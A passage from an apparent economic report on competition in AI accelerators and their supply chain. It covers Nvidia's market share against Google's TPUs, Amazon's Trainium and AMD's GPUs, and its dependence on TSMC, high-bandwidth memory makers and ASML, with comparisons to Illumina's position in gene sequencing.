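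In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, an American startup that designed fast chips for inference, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff rather than buying the company outright. CNBC put the price at $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation that September. Huang told employees that Nvidia was not acquiring Groq, and Groq said that the licence was not exclusive and that it would continue to operate independently. Groq therefore formally survived as a competitor, but it lost the people who had built it. Authorities can investigate such a deal, although companies may not have to report it in advance as they would a merger. The purchase of Hugging Face is a conventional acquisition and should be easier for them to examine.

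## Google, Amazon and AMD as rivals to Nvidia

Google, Amazon and AMD, Nvidia's three main rivals outside China, are too large for Nvidia to hire away most of their leadership, as it did with Groq, a small company. Google designed its chips for its own use and later began selling them. Amazon built up its chip business with the AI developer Anthropic as its main user. AMD, an American chip designer, sells to anyone, as Nvidia does.

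### Google's TPU

Google has used its tensor processing unit (TPU) in its data centres since 2015. The chip passes numbers through a grid of small multipliers, each of which sends its result directly to the next instead of storing it in memory. This saves time and power on the operation AI models use most, but makes the chip less flexible. The first TPU could only run trained models. The second, announced in 2017, could also train them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018.

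Google designs the architecture of its TPU chips, and the American chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical layout and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Broadcom earns a gross margin of about 60% on this work. Broadcom spends about $5,000 to make a TPU v7, the seventh version, and sells it to Google for about $12,000.

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly on them. In October 2025 the two companies confirmed that Anthropic would use about a million TPUs, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis had predicted. Broadcom was to sell about 400,000 of these, the first batch, directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion, according to Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. Anthropic then ordered another $11 billion worth, and Broadcom was delivering complete racks rather than individual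 chips, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025).

That first order works out to $25,000 per chip, or about $10,900 per H100-equivalent. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia's B300, on sale at the same time, cost about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding the rest of the rack. Anthropic therefore paid at least a third less than Nvidia's price for the same peak speed, even though it paid about twice as much per chip as Google does.

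Anthropic's commitments have since grown much larger. Parekh (2026), in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, cites the filing for Anthropic's share sale, which lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion of commitments to Google Cloud. The filing also estimates that Anthropic could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs between 2028 and 2031. Parekh adds these up to roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's total. But the filing doesn't break out how much of the Google Cloud money is for TPUs, and the last item is only an estimate. Only the $161.2 billion is clearly both committed and for TPUs. It is 18% of the $895 billion in computing commitments that the technology analyst Nick Patience reports from the amended filing in November.

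Other large customers are following. SemiAnalysis named Meta as a big TPU customer in 2025. In October 2026 Oracle announced that it would rent out Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, making it the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. The same week, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, on terms that are not public. According to Parekh, OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead adaptation of its frontier models to TPUs, for both training and inference.

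Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity was twice the previous quarter's and close to the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia shipped a year earlier, so Google is about a year behind Nvidia in volume.

It is less clear that Google is catching up. It shipped about 800,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the total capacity of AI chips sold has been growing at the same rate. If that trend continued through 2026, Google's share of new capacity stayed the same.

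### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015 and announced its Trainium chip in 2020. Annapurna leads the design, with help from the chip companies Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from the TPU. Amazon launched Trainium2 in late 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025.

Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's peak speed and costs Amazon roughly $4,000, while an H100 sold for more than $20,000. This comparison slightly overstates Amazon's advantage, because the $4,000 includes no profit for Amazon.

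Anthropic's demand made it worthwhile for Amazon to produce its Trainium chips on a large scale. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in 2025 it began filling data centres in Indiana with Trainium chips for Anthropic to use. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy* (2026) called this one of two "small but meaningful dents" in Nvidia's business. The other was Google's deals with Anthropic. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon had about a million Trainium2 chips running across its Indiana site and a site in Mississippi by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis considered Anthropic the only large outside user of the chips and thought Anthropic needed more of them than Amazon did. Anthropic credits Trainium, along with TPUs and Nvidia's chips, for its progress with Claude.

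In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, partly from satellite images, and its *Changelog* records the correction. The correction alone raises Nvidia's estimated share of all AI computing capacity up to the end of 2025 from 63% to 66%.

No published count of Trainium chips for late 2026 appears to exist. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors in September that Google's TPU business was twice the size of its nearest rival's among the hyperscalers. The rival is presumably Amazon, and Kurian has an obvious interest in making Google look far ahead. Amazon has become somewhat less dependent on Anthropic since OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

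### AMD's GPUs

AMD has competed with Nvidia in graphics chips for two decades and designs its own AI accelerators. Its first big success in AI was the MI300X, launched in December 2023, which Meta used to run its largest Llama model at the time. No leading developer appears to have said that it trained a frontier model mainly on AMD's chips, so AMD's record is much stronger in inference than in training.

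AMD is the best test of whether a lower price alone wins customers on the open market. Its MI355X cost about $10,800 per H100-equivalent in 2025, over a third less than Nvidia's B300. Yet AMD's share of the capacity sold fell from about 11% in 2024 to 5% in the first nine months of 2025, as Nvidia's much faster Blackwell chips arrived. This price comparison is based on peak speed and leaves out the software and networking that make Nvidia's chips easier to use. The discount roughly indicates how much customers value them.

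AMD has since offered its largest customers much more. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises, and the last stage requires a price of $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, so AMD is in effect giving OpenAI a very large discount in the form of shares. Meta signed a similar agreement for another 6 gigawatts in February 2026.

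These orders had only begun to affect AMD's results by the middle of the year. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) reports that AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in its latest quarter. That figure includes ordinary server processors and is less than 8% of Nvidia's $89 billion for the three months to July. AMD also has smaller customers, which matter because they can't design their own chips. The Information's account of the customers that Nvidia's rivals are winning mentions Cirrascale, a cloud provider with 25 data centres.

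### How large is Nvidia's share?

Estimates of Nvidia's share range from 39% to 90%. Most of the spread comes from what they measure.

The highest figure for Nvidia's share of the accelerator market is "roughly 90%", from Advisor Perspectives in August 2026. The article doesn't define the market, but a share that high probably counts revenue and excludes most chips that companies design for themselves. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports two figures published in November by Michael Cembalest, chair of market and investment strategy at JPMorgan's asset management business. Nvidia had 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but only 39% of the capacity that frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy.

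Nvidia accounted for about 65% of the computing capacity sold up to the end of 2025 and Google for 18%, according to Epoch AI's data. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives the most recent figure, which is about 60% of AI computing power for Nvidia in November. The difference is within the margin of error.

| What is measured | Period | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
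| "Accelerator market" | August 2026 | About 90% | Advisor Perspectives |
| AI chip revenue | 2023–2025 | 83% | Cembalest |
| Spending on chips | 2023–2025 | 80% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity sold | 2022–2025 | 65% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power | November 2026 | About 60% | Hindustan Times |
| Capacity contracted by frontier developers | November 2026 | 39% | Cembalest |

Epoch AI's series makes Nvidia's decline look steeper than it was because it covered only Nvidia at first, which put Nvidia's share at 100% in the first quarter of 2022. Google was added late that year, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei in 2024. Nvidia's share of new capacity was about 85% in 2023, with Google as the only rival in the data, 64% in 2024, with all five companies included, and 65% in the first nine months of 2025. Some of the fall after 2023 must come from adding three companies. Nvidia's share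 then held steady for nearly two years, while Google's rose from 14% to 20%, with most of the gain coming from AMD's share.

### Revenue per unit of capacity

Nvidia's share of revenue is larger than its share of capacity, so it must earn more per unit of capacity than its rivals do. With 83% of the revenue and 65% of the capacity, the ratio is

(0.83 / 0.65) / (0.17 / 0.35) ≈ 2.6.

Nvidia would earn about 2.6 times as much as its rivals for each H100-equivalent. But the revenue share comes from Cembalest and covers three years, while the capacity share comes from Epoch AI and covers four. This mismatch is minor, since Nvidia's 2022 chips make up only about 2% of its total capacity. A greater problem is that the revenue figure may include networking equipment or cover a different set of companies. The ratio is also sensitive to the revenue share. If that share were 90%, the ratio would be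 4.8.

Epoch AI's own spending estimates avoid the mismatch because they cover the same chips and dates as its capacity estimates. The table below totals the spending estimates for 2023 to 2025, using the corrected number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete.

| Company | Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Share | Spending ($ billion) | Share | Dollars per H100-equivalent |
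|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 11.1 | 65% | 231 | 80% | 20,800 |
| Google | 3.1 | 18% | 21 | 7% | 6,800 |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 7% | 6 | 2% | 5,900 |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | 10 | 3% | 9,800 |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% | 22 | 8% | 31,100 |

On this basis Nvidia earned about 2.1 times as much per unit as its rivals together. Huawei, which sells in a market that governments have largely closed off, raises the rivals' average. Without Huawei, Nvidia earned nearly three times as much. (Amazon's spending and price are for Trainium2 only, because Epoch AI gives no price for the older chips.)

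The figures for Google and Amazon exclude those companies' profit, so neither ratio means that Nvidia charges customers two or three times what they would pay elsewhere. AMD's price is the only other one in the table that ordinary customers outside China paid, and it is a little under half of Nvidia's.

If Illumina's 70% in 2014 was a share of revenue, its share of sequencing data was even higher, because its data were much cheaper than its rivals'. Customers who wanted the lowest cost had to buy from Illumina. Outside China, by contrast, Nvidia's chips are the most expensive per unit of peak capacity, which gives its customers a stronger reason to look for alternatives.

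The market also appears more concentrated by spending, with an HHI of about 6,500, than by capacity, with an HHI of about 4,700. The spending figure is close to the 6,576 for sequencing revenue in 2022.

### How firm is the 39%?

Nvidia's 39% share of contracted capacity, a figure from Cembalest, is the strongest evidence that its position will weaken. The rest consists of custom chips from Broadcom (24%), Google's TPUs (16%), AMD's GPUs (15%) and Amazon's Trainium (6%). In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to build 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, and OpenAI also made a 6-gigawatt deal with AMD that month.

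If Cembalest measured capacity in gigawatts, those two deals may account for all of Broadcom's and AMD's shares. Broadcom's ten gigawatts would be 24% of about 42, and AMD's six would be 15% of 40, so both shares fit a total of around 40 gigawatts. Without the two deals, Nvidia would have 39 / 61, or 64%, of the remainder, almost exactly its share of the capacity already sold. The predicted fall in Nvidia's share would then depend largely on whether OpenAI carries out both deals.

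OpenAI has started on the Broadcom plan and, according to Parekh, was due to install its first custom chips by the end of 2026. But it has also made large promises to Nvidia, including the Ohio campus, and Huang wrote in August that OpenAI would spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia's servers by 2030. OpenAI may not be able to pay for everything it has announced. Contracts with weaker suppliers are already in doubt. Patience notes that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion agreement with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline.

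The 39% also covers only frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May that these companies used a minority of the world's AI computing capacity, which was then about 20 million H100-equivalents, but predicted that the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic would grow quickly. Smaller customers have fewer alternatives to Nvidia and may stay with it for longer.

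Even if every contract goes ahead, much of the business will go to Broadcom, which helps design both TPUs and OpenAI's chips. Up to 40% of the contracted capacity could go through it, slightly more than Nvidia's 39%. Broadcom expects $115 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, with Anthropic as its largest customer for custom chips in both years, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. The 2027 forecast is only slightly more than Nvidia's data centre revenue in one quarter of 2026.

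### Why chip buyers can become chip makers

A company that buys enough chips can save more by designing its own than the design costs. Between January and early November 2025, Google bought TPUs with a capacity of about 2.2 million H100-equivalents for about $10 billion. The same capacity in Nvidia's B200 chips, at about $37,000 each, would have cost around $32 billion. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so most of the difference is Nvidia's profit. Google saved about $22 billion, and the saving is still large after it pays for its own engineers and software.

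Google also didn't need its own factories. TSMC makes chips for anyone who can pay and secure capacity, and companies such as Broadcom and Marvell sell the design skills a newcomer lacks. A buyer that designs its own chip is also the chip's first customer, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to trust an unproven product. It also controls much of the software that runs on the chip, which reduces the protection Nvidia gets from CUDA.

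However, size alone is not enough to rival Nvidia. Meta and Microsoft also design chips, but they make far fewer than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI's data on chip owners. Google designed TPUs for about a decade before it began selling them to others in large numbers.

No sequencing customer could have saved that much. The whole market is worth about $5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Google saved in ten months. A laboratory that spent $250 million a year, 5% of the market, would save about $167 million a year if building its own machines cut its costs by two thirds. But it would first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and wait eight years or more for a working sequencer. It also had no equivalent of TSMC to make the enzymes, flow cells and optics to its design, and it risked a patent suit if it used Illumina's chemistry.

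The nearest parallel to Google is BGI, an Illumina customer that became a competitor by buying Complete Genomics. Like Google, BGI had the advantage of being its own first customer, although it did not design its first product from scratch as Google did. By 2023 BGI and MGI had more sequencing revenue than any other rival of Illumina, despite the earlier US ban on their machines. Google and Amazon face no such ban. The one large customer that became a manufacturer therefore did better than the startups, which suggests that Google is a greater threat to Nvidia than another startup like Groq would be.

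### Signs of a price response

Nvidia's gross margin was still about 75% in October 2026, so competition has not forced it into broad price cuts. But SemiAnalysis argues that large customers get some of the benefit of Google's TPUs "even before turning one on", because the threat of switching helps them bargain with Nvidia.

OpenAI's dealings with Nvidia fit that argument. When OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, Parekh writes, Nvidia quickly made a new deal with it, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. Nvidia has since invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI and guaranteed part of its rent in Ohio. This support works partly like a discount, but it does not lower the invoice price or Nvidia's gross margin. Nvidia may also have had other reasons to invest, such as expecting its OpenAI shares to rise, and no public figures separate these motives.

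If Nvidia's investments and guarantees are a form of price cut in response to rivals, they have gone mainly to its largest customers. A university or small company that buys Nvidia's chips gets neither. Illumina also cut prices most on its biggest machines, but any laboratory that could afford a NovaSeq X got the lower prices.

### Losing share while sales double

People often respond to forecasts of Nvidia's decline by saying that share matters little in a market growing this fast, and the arithmetic supports them. If the total capacity sold grows 2.5-fold in a year, Nvidia's share of new sales could fall from 65% to 52% and the capacity it sold would still double (0.52 × 2.5 / 0.65 = 2). The capacity Nvidia sold did double between 2024 and 2025, with no clear loss of share.

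Forecasts about rivals also sound more threatening to Nvidia than they are. Shilov (2026) reports an analyst's prediction that Google could build more AI accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells, and adds that this would not necessarily be a problem for Nvidia. Nvidia could sell fewer chips than Google builds and still have far more revenue.

The reply is convincing for Nvidia's shareholders, and rising sales also pay for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead. But Nvidia's share still matters to governments and customers, however much its sales grow. If Nvidia supplies 52% of new capacity, an export rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss nearly half of it, and a large developer that Nvidia refused to supply could buy elsewhere.

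Growing demand also makes it easier for rivals to enter the market. A developer that needs twice as much computing power next year can run the additional work on TPUs and keep all its Nvidia chips. Illumina's rivals lacked this advantage. Sequencing revenue was roughly flat after 2021, so most of the sales they gained had to come from money laboratories were already spending with other suppliers.

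The same growth makes it hard to tell why customers are buying from Nvidia's rivals. Some may prefer the other chips, while others may be unable to get enough from Nvidia. Both reasons probably apply to Anthropic, which pays less for TPUs but is also so short of capacity that it would take almost any chip that works. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

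Supply limits Nvidia's rivals as well. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that "we can ship significantly more", but he worried that customers' data centres would not be ready in time and said the forecast could rise if Broadcom secured more supply (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). As long as every supplier can sell nearly all it makes, market share depends heavily on how many chips each can get made. Anthropic's five-year leases suggest that some customers will keep using TPUs after the shortage ends, but most of Nvidia's customers have not yet had to choose between chips that were equally easy to get.

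## The chip suppliers that Nvidia and its rivals share

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators, also makes Google's, Amazon's and AMD's. A customer who switches from Nvidia to one of them usually still depends on TSMC's factories. Two other inputs are about as concentrated. Three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

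### From wafer to processor

An accelerator's processor starts as part of a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. TSMC coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the material and repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ASML's machines produce.

TSMC took about 70% of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Its share of leading accelerators is higher, probably close to 100% outside China. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that almost every AI company was working with TSMC, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). TSMC names its process generations in nanometres, and newer ones have smaller numbers. Most leading accelerators use the 3- and 5-nanometre generations, which brought in 33% and 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue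 in the third quarter of 2026, as 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*. The newest, 2-nanometre, brought in 8%.

A new chip designer does not reduce the dependence on shared suppliers if it uses them too. Suppose Nvidia has 65% of accelerator sales and one rival has 35%, which gives an HHI of 5,450. If a newcomer takes 20 points from Nvidia, the index falls to 3,650. But if TSMC makes all three companies' chips, the index for manufacturing stays at 10,000. An earthquake in Taiwan, a blockade of the island or an export rule aimed at TSMC could halt supply to all three. TSMC is also building in Arizona and Japan, but it plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere.

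TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, slightly lower than in the previous quarter. *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes the fall to the new 2-nanometre process, so customers had not bargained the price down. If anything, TSMC's position is getting stronger. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought the company was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

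TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips, with new factories due to start in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. In October it announced another factory in Taiwan for the first half of 2028, so even TSMC needs at least 15 months to go from decision to production. Meanwhile, it is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

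### Packaging

A finished processor still has to be joined to its memory. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which places the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin slab. The slab's wiring is much denser than a circuit board's, so data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines have run at full capacity since 2024 and have orders into 2027, according to 赵 in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美*. Over 98% of packages already work, according to the headline of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, so much more output would have to come from new lines. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for the equipment at seven to nine months or more.

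Wafer counts also understate the shortage, because packages are getting bigger. The largest pattern a standard machine can print in one exposure covers 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times that size and is developing packages 14 times as large. By simple geometry, a wafer has room for about 12 square packages of the current size but three of the larger ones. This is one reason TSMC is working on rectangular panels to replace round wafers for packaging.

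Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that packaging will also become more expensive. The price matters less than packaging capacity, because if packaging an accelerator costs $1,000, a 20% rise adds $200 to a product that Nvidia sells for around $40,000.

### Memory from three companies

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of a dozen or so thin chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that memory accounted for nearly half the cost of making Nvidia's B200.

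The HBM revenue shares below come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The third-quarter estimates from the investment firm Bernstein and the UBS forecast are from 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. TrendForce's figures for all DRAM are from 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

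| Measure | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Share of HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Estimated HBM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | No estimate |
| Share of all DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Forecast share of HBM shipped in 2027, by storage capacity | 39% | 41% | At most 20% |

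Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose 12 percentage points in one quarter, almost twice as many as Illumina lost in four years. Bernstein estimates that Samsung then overtook SK hynix. The estimate is rough because it is based on Korean export statistics by region, but Counterpoint's count shows a shift in the same direction. Micron passed Samsung in 2025 but fell behind it again in 2026.

HBM shares can move this fast because suppliers compete again with every new generation, and Nvidia has to approve each maker's product before using it. Samsung began mass shipments of the latest generation, HBM4, in February. According to TrendForce, problems with data signals delayed customers' approval of SK hynix's product and pushed full production into the third quarter. A laboratory that has validated a sequencing test on Illumina's machines has no comparable point when it must test everything again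 regardless of supplier.

Even so, the contest did little to reduce concentration. The HHI for HBM fell from 4,246 to about 3,900, and the same three companies still had the whole market.

Accelerator designers also compete for memory with the makers of servers, PCs and phones. HBM was only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and 14% of SK hynix's, by Bernstein's and TrendForce's figures. Ordinary DRAM has become so profitable that memory makers have less reason to favour HBM. When HBM4 was late, SK hynix switched some production to memory for servers and phones. Its operating margin in the third quarter was 80%, and it had long-term agreements with 14 major customers, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*.

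TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and by 15% to 20% for DRAM including HBM, which suggests that HBM prices were rising faster. Long-term agreements cap the price of about half of what customers buy. A newcomer without such an agreement has to pay the market price and may not find a supplier.

### How booked capacity holds back a good design

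Suppose a new designer has an excellent accelerator and customers for a million a year. At 12 packages per wafer and a yield of 98%, it needs about 7,100 CoWoS wafers a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will process 130,000 a month by the end of 2026, so the newcomer needs 5.5% of that capacity. If other customers have already booked 97%, only 3,900 wafers a month remain, enough for about 550,000 accelerators a year. The packaging shortage would then prevent nearly half the newcomer's sales, even though customers want its chip. The newcomer also needs memory and wafers for the chips themselves on the same schedule, because a shortage of either would leave some of its packaging capacity unused.

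TSMC decides how much capacity to build by studying the plans of its customers and their customers years ahead. It has even sent teams to check that American data centres are being built on schedule and have power. A chip designer without a track record will find it hard to pass such checks, while Nvidia can offer $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging in September.

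However, the bookings have not shut out large rivals. The same article reports that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had won more 3-nanometre capacity. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia's share of CoWoS will fall in 2027 while AMD uses more. Morgan Stanley linked AMD's increase to processors for AI agents, so AMD may not make more accelerators. TSMC also has a reason to supply Nvidia's rivals, since it would be in a weaker position if one customer bought most of its output. The bookings therefore seem to delay large rivals and threaten small ones most, though nobody publishes how much capacity small designers request but don't get.

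A designer can also avoid some of the shortages. Groq's first chip used neither HBM nor CoWoS and kept its data in memory on the processor. But each chip held only 230 megabytes, so running a large model took hundreds of them.

The suppliers are expanding quickly. The CoWoS figures below come from AsiaAI.FYI and, for 2027, from Chen's July report. The EUV figures are based on ASML (2026), which gives the company's 2026 capacity for standard EUV machines and the percentage increases it plans for 2027 and is considering for 2028.

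| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoWoS wafers per month | 130,000 | At least 200,000 | 260,000 |
| EUV machines per year | About 65 | About 85 | About 110 |

If the computing capacity sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow more than sixfold in two years. Even if CoWoS output doubles in that time, each packaged wafer would have to carry three times as much capacity. Faster chips will supply part of that increase. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. The shortage could also end suddenly if AI companies cut their spending, and the suppliers with the most new factories would then suffer most.

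### ASML and its patents

Every maker of leading-edge processors depends on ASML, which said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers have shown interest in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026).

ASML makes all of the world's EUV machines, but its gross margin was 57.5% in the third quarter, below TSMC's and well below Nvidia's. One likely reason is that it has only a handful of EUV customers, and they can refuse to buy. Since 2023, ASML has sold a more precise machine, called High-NA, for over €300 million. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, does not plan to start using it until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.

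ASML's EUV machines show how little a monopoly may depend on patents. In each machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that emits EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of it. If the light reflects off 11 surfaces on its way to the wafer, about 2% (0.7¹¹) arrives. If a rival's mirrors reflected 65%, only 0.9% would arrive. With less than half the light, the rival's machine would print far fewer wafers per hour, even if it copied ASML's design exactly.

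Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser for ASML's EUV machines. ASML bought Cymer, which developed its light source, in 2013 and a quarter of Zeiss's chip optics business a few years later. In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, promised €1.38 billion for its research and bought 23% of its shares. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin mass production with EUV until around 2019. A rival would need suppliers of similar quality, and customers willing to test its faulty early machines for years when ASML's already work.

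ASML and its suppliers hold thousands of patents, including ones on the droplet source, the optics, the moving stages and the software that corrects errors in the printed pattern. Patents usually last 20 years, so almost all those filed before the first EUV machines of 2006 have expired or soon will. Cymer was already patenting tin light sources in the early 2000s. No company has used the expired patents to bring out an EUV machine. This test is incomplete, because the later patents on making the machine fast and reliable, which a competitor would most want to use, are still in force.

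Nikon's experience is better evidence. It once led the lithography market and built its own EUV test machine in the 2000s, but gave up before production. In 2019 ASML and Zeiss settled a patent dispute over older technology by paying Nikon €150 million, and Nikon and ASML licensed lithography patents to each other. The full terms are not public, so the licence may not cover everything Nikon would need for EUV. Still, Nikon did not return to EUV even though it had experience, customers and legal access to at least some of the patents.

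BGI had a working sequencer ready to sell when Illumina's patents ended, but no company appears to have a finished EUV machine ready for when ASML's patents expire. The closest is a prototype in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had produced EUV light but not working chips, and that former ASML engineers had helped build it. ASML can protect its engineers' experience with secrecy and employment contracts, and unlike a patented invention, that experience doesn't enter the public domain on a fixed date.

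### Attempts to enter

Samsung, TSMC's oldest rival at the leading edge, has tried to compete on price. In September 2025 I-Connect007 relayed a report that Samsung had cut the price of a 2-nanometre wafer to about $20,000, a third less than TSMC's, which implies that TSMC charged about $30,000. This discount matters little to an accelerator designer. If a wafer yields 50 good processors and each accelerator uses two, switching saves $400 per accelerator, or 1% of a $40,000 price. A delay or a higher rate of faulty chips would cost far more. Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla in July 2025, but it had about 7% of the contract manufacturing market that year.

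Intel began producing chips with its most advanced process, 18A, in 2025. It was also the first company to install ASML's newest machine, the High-NA, but that was evidently not enough to win TSMC's customers. In 2024, Intel's manufacturing arm worked almost entirely for Intel itself and lost $13.4 billion. The US government and Nvidia bought shares in Intel in 2025, but Nvidia did not commit to having Intel make its accelerators.

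Intel may have a better chance in packaging. Its EMIB process joins chips with small silicon bridges instead of the large slab that CoWoS needs. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July when responding to competition from EMIB. AsiaAI.FYI reports that chip designers are looking at Intel, Amkor in the United States, and UMC in Taiwan. They are looking elsewhere because TSMC is full, and some may return when it isn't. Amkor has also signed a ten-year agreement to provide packaging services to TSMC in Arizona, which adds capacity but doesn't give designers a supplier independent of TSMC.

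Japan's government and several large companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips. It uses technology from IBM and showed its first working transistors in July 2025. Rapidus aims to start mass production in 2027, two years after TSMC, but has not yet shown it can make good chips in large numbers at a competitive cost. Terafab, a chipmaking project of Tesla and SpaceX, may not become a rival to TSMC, because the two are discussing a partnership. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the factory.

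Samsung, Intel and Rapidus all buy EUV machines from ASML. Their success would make the industry less dependent on TSMC but bring ASML more orders.

Attempts to replace ASML's machines are at a much earlier stage. Canon, the Japanese camera and equipment maker, launched a machine in 2023 that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but no chipmaker appears to use it for leading processors. Substrate, a San Francisco startup, raised $100 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what three ASML customers promised for research in 2012. It wants to print chips with X-rays in its own factories. Another American startup, xLight, is developing a powerful light source based on a particle accelerator, with up to $150 million from the US government. It plans to connect the source to ASML's machines, so its success would improve them.

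## Who owns the computers that train frontier models

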